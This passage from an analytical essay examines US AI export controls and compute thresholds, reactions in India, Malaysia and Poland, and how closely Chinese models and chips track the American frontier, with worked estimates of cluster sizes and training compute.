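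The threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The largest developers of such models must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, uses the same figure. In both states the threshold triggers disclosure and safety duties, as it did in 2023. Neither law treats developers differently by nationality or limits what a foreign country may buy.

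Its future is uncertain even there. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state rules in several areas.

Han Kun's lawyers mentioned the figure to Chinese clients in April 2026 as part of the history of American controls, and treated it as a compliance matter. They used the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights to show that regulators were shifting their attention from chips to model training and its results.

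A fixed threshold is also a poor way to maintain a lasting hierarchy. Officials set it above the training compute of every model that existed in 2023, but as chips improve and companies build larger clusters, more developers exceed it each year, including some outside the United States. Officials would have had to keep raising the threshold to continue distinguishing the leading developers from the rest.

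### A lasting aim and an uncertain lead

There is a strong case that America's aim towards China is lasting. In 2024 Biden's Commerce Department moved to monitor, and perhaps cut off, Chinese developers' access to American clouds. Under a Republican president, the same department has now restricted their access to American chips in data centres abroad. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America’s lead in the AI race". Morrison Foerster's lawyers, who have no stake in the Chinese argument, also saw a clear trend towards wider controls since October 2022, though one that moved "in fits and starts".

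The January easing was one of those interruptions, and it shows that Washington weighs the aim against others, such as selling chips. Four years under two presidents is also a short time from which to infer permanence. The evidence that Washington still wants to assign every country a place in the hierarchy is weaker. It dropped the caps, withdrew the March draft and began promoting exports. Its newest restrictions apply to a short list of countries, which it can lengthen or shorten at will. That discretion may be the most durable part of the system, since it depends on the worldwide jurisdiction that BIS kept.

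The Chinese scholars who saw the most continuity in American policy did not think it would secure a lasting advantage. Yao and Li interpreted the licensing plans as a sign of anxiety about relative decline. They expected such controls to slow America's competitors for a while and then split the world into an American camp and another that had to develop on its own.

Cai was more cautious. Guancha.cn asked her about the American scholar Gary Marcus's argument that the United States could not win the AI race because Chinese models had nearly caught up. She took him to mean that the two countries might alternate in the lead, and agreed that nobody would settle the competition for good. But she said that while the abilities of models spread readily, chips and computing power remain scarce. She also said American pressure would not automatically make China stronger, and might "entrench the technology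 gap" if Chinese companies merely duplicated one another's work or settled for inferior substitutes.

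## Whether the rules held China and developing countries back

Two Chinese predictions about the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 are hard to reconcile. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun expected the rule to keep developing countries, including China, from making their own progress, while commentators such as Ma Jihua expected it to fail and to speed up Chinese self-reliance.

The rule's record cannot show whether it held countries back, because BIS dropped the country tiers before exporters had to comply with them. Some investors may have postponed data centres in the four months before BIS did so, but nobody is known to have measured this. The 2023 reporting requirement did not limit anyone's computing power. Any effect on China must therefore have come mainly from the chip controls that Washington began imposing in October 2022. For the middle tier, the evidence consists of what the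 caps would have allowed and what the affected governments said about them.

### What a capped country could have trained

A middle-tier country could have imported chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million by the end of 2027, a figure that the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) confirms. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a February 2025 brief from an Indian defence think tank, works through the conversion for Nvidia's H100, multiplying its speed of about 990 trillion operations a second by the 16 bits in each number:

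990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 chips.

The brief also gave a second reading, which put the cap at only about 25,000 chips because it used the higher speed that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which a chip skips some of the data. The White House's own figure of 50,000 rules this reading out. But six weeks after the rule came out, a specialist in one of the capped countries was still unsure whether the cap was about 25,000 chips or twice that.

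A single cluster of 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days, at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier. When BIS issued the rule, no existing model was large enough to need a licence under the 10^26 threshold for closed weights. The same cluster could have repeated the training of GPT-4, at the leaked figure of 2 × 10^25 operations, in about 12 days. These figures favour the American side, because a country with that much computing power is not shut out of AI.

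However, the example describes the start of 2025, and the cap ran for three years. CSIS drew on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If the largest runs of early 2025 took about 10^26 operations, fourfold annual growth would bring them to 6.4 × 10^27 by early 2028. The capped country's cluster would need about ten years for a run of that size.

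CSIS converted the cap of 50,000 H100s into newer hardware and got about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 of its GB300s. The counts are lower only because each newer chip is much faster, and the total processing performance (TPP) allowed is the same. A country under the cap would have lost ground because its top-tier competitors had no cap.

The example also assumes that a government could gather all the chips in one place, which few could have done. BIS, not the national government, would have allocated chips under the cap, granting licences on a first-come, first-served basis, according to *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. Banks, cloud companies and state laboratories in the same country would have competed for the same allocation. A government that won every licence would still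 have needed around $1.25 billion for the chips, at the price CSIS used, and a site with enough electricity. During the 58 days of training, it could not have used those chips for other work, such as answering questions from hospitals or tax offices.

Other provisions would have made the cap less severe than it looks. Validated companies, small orders and American cloud companies' data centres all had separate allowances. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a report from the American research firm Rhodium Group, adds that weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count against the cap. The H20 is slow for training but useful for running finished models. Most middle-tier countries could therefore have used AI widely. Countries had more reason to worry if they hoped to train leading models or host very large data centres.

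### What India, Malaysia and Poland said

The rule was a less immediate problem for India's government than for its companies. The government was sourcing only about 10,000 chips for its national AI programme, a fifth of the national cap. An unnamed official told the Economic Times that the rule was "not an immediate crisis", according to Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?*, which wrongly describes the cap as annual. But the conglomerate Reliance was planning a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia in Gujarat. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment, the site could hold about 700,000 of them, or 14 times the national cap. Reliance would have needed validated status, and even that would have allowed it only 320,000 by 2027.

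In April 2025, the think tank Carnegie India brought Indian and American officials together with companies and lawyers. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reported the predominant Indian view that the rule would hamper American firms' data centres in India and India's ability to develop models. An executive from an American semiconductor firm warned that demand would soon exceed the cap, which the executive estimated at roughly 17,000 next-generation chips. Chip sellers have an interest in forecasting high demand, but the executive's estimate of the cap falls between the two CSIS conversions.

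The participants still thought the rule's purpose was sound. They recommended that Washington base the caps on a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. They were asking for a better place in the ranking, and their proposal would have kept the political criterion that Guo attacked. They may have chosen this wording because they were addressing the Trump administration. Participants also complained about unreliable power, slow approvals and a shortage of finance, so lifting the cap would have removed only one of several obstacles.

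Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, became more pessimistic about the US restrictions within five weeks. On 16 January, he said that existing data centres would be unaffected and that the government would wait and see (Bernama, *US AI Chip Export Restrictions Will Not Impact Malaysia’s Existing Data Centres*, 2025). By 19 February, he expected difficulties for new AI data centres, though not for the domestic data centre industry as a whole (Bernama, *Malaysia’s AI Data Centre Development To Be Impacted By Recent US Restrictions*, 2025). Malaysia had a lot to lose, as CSIS described it as on track to become the world's third-largest data centre location by 2026.

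Losing a data centre would have deprived Malaysia of investment, jobs and tax revenue. The effect on its AI capability would have depended on who was going to use the chips, since a data centre in Johor that rents them to foreign companies does not by itself produce a Malaysian model. In that case, the harm would have been more like losing a factory than being shut out of AI research. The complaint would still have some basis, because the right to development also covers ordinary economic growth.

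Polish ministers complained mainly about status. Poland was using less than a tenth of its new limit, according to government sources cited in Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025). The deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, did not expect the rule to halt Polish AI work in the short term but saw a possible problem later. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from Poland's institute of international affairs (PISM), took the same view. But Standerski's superior, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington did not understand that it had "a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). In remarks translated in Small Wars Journal, President Andrzej Duda regretted that Poland had landed in the "second basket" of states.

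Poland's case thus supports the Chinese charge that the rule ranked countries, but offers little support for the charge that it deprived them. In response to the ministers' anger, the American side promised Warsaw consultations within two days.

All of these officials were describing harm they expected. None could have reported a shortage caused by the caps, which never took effect. India, Malaysia and Poland were also among the middle-tier countries most likely to reach a limit. MP-IDSA criticised the rule but judged that most countries in the tier needed less computing power than it allowed them. For a poor country with few data centres, the cap would mainly have limited later growth.

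### How close Chinese models have come

China is a much better test because the chip controls against it have operated for four years. If the controls were meant to keep Chinese models well behind American ones, they have not succeeded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

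Raschka's measure of the lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. It stood at 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is greater. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

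The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the ability that most worries the American government. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding, published before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, that open models trail closed ones there by six to seven months. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

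Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It also found that from January 2026 the best open models, many of them Chinese, were an average of four months behind on the same index.

In early 2025, BIS believed that Chinese developers would become less competitive as American companies moved to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips, according to Rhodium Group. Those chips have since spread, but the measured gap between American and Chinese models has not widened. However, Chinese companies rented chips abroad and acquired others through smuggling, and from January 2026 Washington was willing to license some sales of the H200, so it is unclear how far behind Chinese models would be if the controls had worked as BIS intended.

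American companies and officials offer another explanation for China's progress, which is that Chinese companies distil American models. If distillation accounts for much of the progress, it undermines the claim of self-reliance as well as the controls. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) replied in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot had improved its model after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot attributes the performance of its earlier Kimi K3 mainly to its own design work. The new release is limited evidence against the view that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying, since a company could have collected American outputs before the defences improved.

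#### Whether a Chinese model has passed 10^26 operations

No known public source shows that any Chinese model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Moonshot does not appear to have published a training compute figure for Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro, so outsiders have to estimate it.

DeepSeek disclosed enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for a reasonable calculation. V3 is a sparse model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion at a time, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives:

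6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a thirtieth of the threshold. Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose it uses the same share of them at a time as V3, about 154 billion, and trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's Qwen-3 models did:

6 × (1.54 × 10^11) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

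This estimate is a third of the threshold, but both inputs are assumptions. With three times as much data, the total would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The estimate also leaves out later training by trial and error, which can require a lot of compute. K3 may therefore have passed the threshold or stayed well below it. If it stayed below, a model close to the American frontier would not have triggered a reporting requirement meant to identify the most powerful systems.

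### Chips still limit Chinese developers

Chinese companies have reached this position with far less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls many of them "compute-poor" and calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. With less compute, a company runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. Moonshot, for example, came close to its server limit and stopped accepting new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

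A shortage of compute may also affect which models companies release. 佘 pointed out that between late July and late October 2026, Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which are faster and cheaper to run, while American companies released several flagship models. The release of K3.1 Pro ended that run. 佘 named both compute and money as Chinese disadvantages, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two. A company may spend a tenth as much as a competitor because it cannot buy chips or because investors have given it less. An estimate in Guancha.cn's interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University put private investment in AI in the United States in 2025 at about 23 times China's, though Cai pointed out that this omits Chinese state funding. American export controls therefore cannot explain the whole difference in spending.

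More direct evidence comes from DeepSeek, which has acknowledged that the controls significantly impede it by limiting its access to chips, according to Rhodium Group. DeepSeek has been praised for succeeding with little hardware, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, except perhaps to excuse a delay.

One response has been to use chips more efficiently. Moonshot developed a new way for a model's layers to draw on earlier ones, and used it to match a conventional model's performance with 20 per cent less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. This fits Renmin University scholar Di Dongsheng's argument that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers towards better algorithms. But a 20 per cent saving is too small to close a tenfold gap in spending. Moonshot also published the technique, so American companies can apply it to their larger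 clusters.

#### Self-reliance in chips

The prediction that China would become self-reliant has come true in its AI chip market, but much less in chip manufacturing. Before the 2022 controls, domestic suppliers had less than 10 per cent of the market. Their share rose to nearly 50 per cent in three years, said Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. Chen thinks the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" among Chinese companies, which concluded they had to build their own supply chain.

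By contrast, Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, portrays Huawei as far behind Nvidia. By his figures, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17-fold by 2027. He judges that Huawei's newest chip still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and cites an estimate that Huawei will probably supply only 1 to 2 per cent of advanced AI computing capacity. Feith supports the controls and has reason to stress their success, but his figures are compatible with Chen's. Washington removed most of Nvidia's best products from the Chinese market, so domestic companies' share of what remained would have risen even if their output had not.

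SMIC, the foundry that manufactures Huawei's AI chips, reportedly raised the proportion that worked from 20 to 40 per cent in about a year, doubling the number of usable chips from each wafer. Rhodium Group, which cited the Financial Times for these figures in early 2025, identified the South Korean high-bandwidth memory that Huawei's chips needed as the next bottleneck. Huawei had six months to stockpile this memory between the first press reports of a US ban and the ban itself, but any stockpile would eventually run out.

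Chen adds that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and did not train it on Nvidia hardware. The second claim is weak evidence unless DeepSeek confirms it. Adapting a finished model to run on a Huawei chip is much easier than training one on thousands of them, and only training one would show that China can build frontier models without Nvidia.

Rhodium Group judged that by early 2025 Washington had implicitly accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of its policy and hoped that Chinese suppliers would be too busy at home to compete abroad. Ma and others had presented this self-reliance as a miscalculation, but American officials already expected it, so it does not by itself prove that the policy failed. The critics' stronger claim was that Chinese suppliers would take the markets that American companies lost, but China does not yet have the spare chips to do that.

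Cai's account fits this mixed record better than either of the January predictions. She said the controls had failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier. She expected continued American pressure to raise costs in the short term, then prompt a push for substitutes, and perhaps, after a long process, lead to a leap in ability. The evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese chipmakers are at the substitution stage, while Chinese model developers have advanced further than their hardware would suggest. Chen similarly thinks the controls slowed leading Chinese laboratories but may still harm American interests over time.

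### What China offers developing countries

Guo presented China as the alternative to an American order in AI. The most substantial part of that alternative is the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already released. Gordon (2026) reported in the Fortune article *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that these models cost users far less than American ones. A ministry or university can also download such a model without an American export licence, adapt it to a local language, and keep using it if relations with Beijing deteriorate.

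The user still needs hardware. Stored at four bits for each parameter, a model of Kimi K3's size takes up:

(2.8 × 10^12) × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of the model takes at least 18 of them, which would cost about $450,000 by CSIS's estimate of the price. That is a large sum for a university in a poor country, but 18 chips is only about 1% of the 1,700 that a single buyer could have ordered each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule. The American caps would not have prevented developing countries from running Chinese models. For many of them, the price of the chips and the supply of electricity would have been larger obstacles.

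In mid-2026, the US government abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The American news outlet Semafor reported that this caused major disruption for foreign companies and governments that relied on them. The controls gave foreign users a stronger reason to look for alternatives than the Diffusion Rule had, because they interrupted work already under way, while the rule's country caps threatened future supply. Users running downloaded models would not have faced this interruption.

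#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing's main institutional offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. In May 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) found that the proposal was still light on logistical and administrative detail, and that developing countries had not backed it even though they used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese workshops. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping presented it as a group of 29 countries that would help align global rules and technical standards.

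Twenty-nine members is real progress since May, but it is well below the roughly eighty countries and UN bodies in the UN "group of friends" on AI capacity building, which China leads with Zambia and which requires less of its participants. Xi promised support for open source and presented China as a benefactor of developing nations. He also attacked the "overstretching" of national security in AI, without naming the United States.

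These are pledges about rules, training and access to models. There is no known public record of the organisation supplying a member with chips, a data centre or a set amount of computing time. Kyle Chan, a technology analyst cited by Semafor, wrote that China's AI diplomacy had symbolic significance but not "much substance". The organisation was a few months old by December 2026, so the lack of deliveries may reflect its age. China has provided some help in other ways, such as seminars and a cooperation centre with Laos that is meant to help build infrastructure and train specialists. Basu considers such programmes valuable to participating countries but expects Beijing to keep control over the technology.

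China's chip shortage is a more lasting obstacle. Its leading AI company has had to turn away new subscribers, so the country has little computing power to give away, and every Huawei chip sent to Africa or South-East Asia is one fewer for a Chinese developer. Until Chinese factories produce many more chips, Beijing can offer its partners many models but little hardware. Those partners would run Chinese models largely on American chips, which would leave Washington with much of its influence over what they can build.

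Some governments are also wary of the Chinese models. Officials told Semafor in Geneva that they worried about undisclosed training data and answers that follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan. Users can change some of this behaviour because the weights are open. Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco have built on Chinese models with less apparent concern. A US State Department spokesperson predicted that Chinese promises of partnership would end in dependency. Washington has an obvious interest in giving that warning, but Di's advice that Beijing subsidise Chinese AI abroad makes it plausible.

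Officials in Cameroon and Tanzania had not committed to either American or Chinese AI. The director of Cameroon's IT agency described a pilot of a small model for civil servants, trained on the government's own data and running on an IBM mainframe. In Tanzania, Chinese firms built the national fibre network with Chinese state loans. Nkundwe Mwasaga of the country's ICT Commission was developing a national model that start-ups could build on with either American or Chinese AI. He said that "America leads the pack" and that China was "just catching up".
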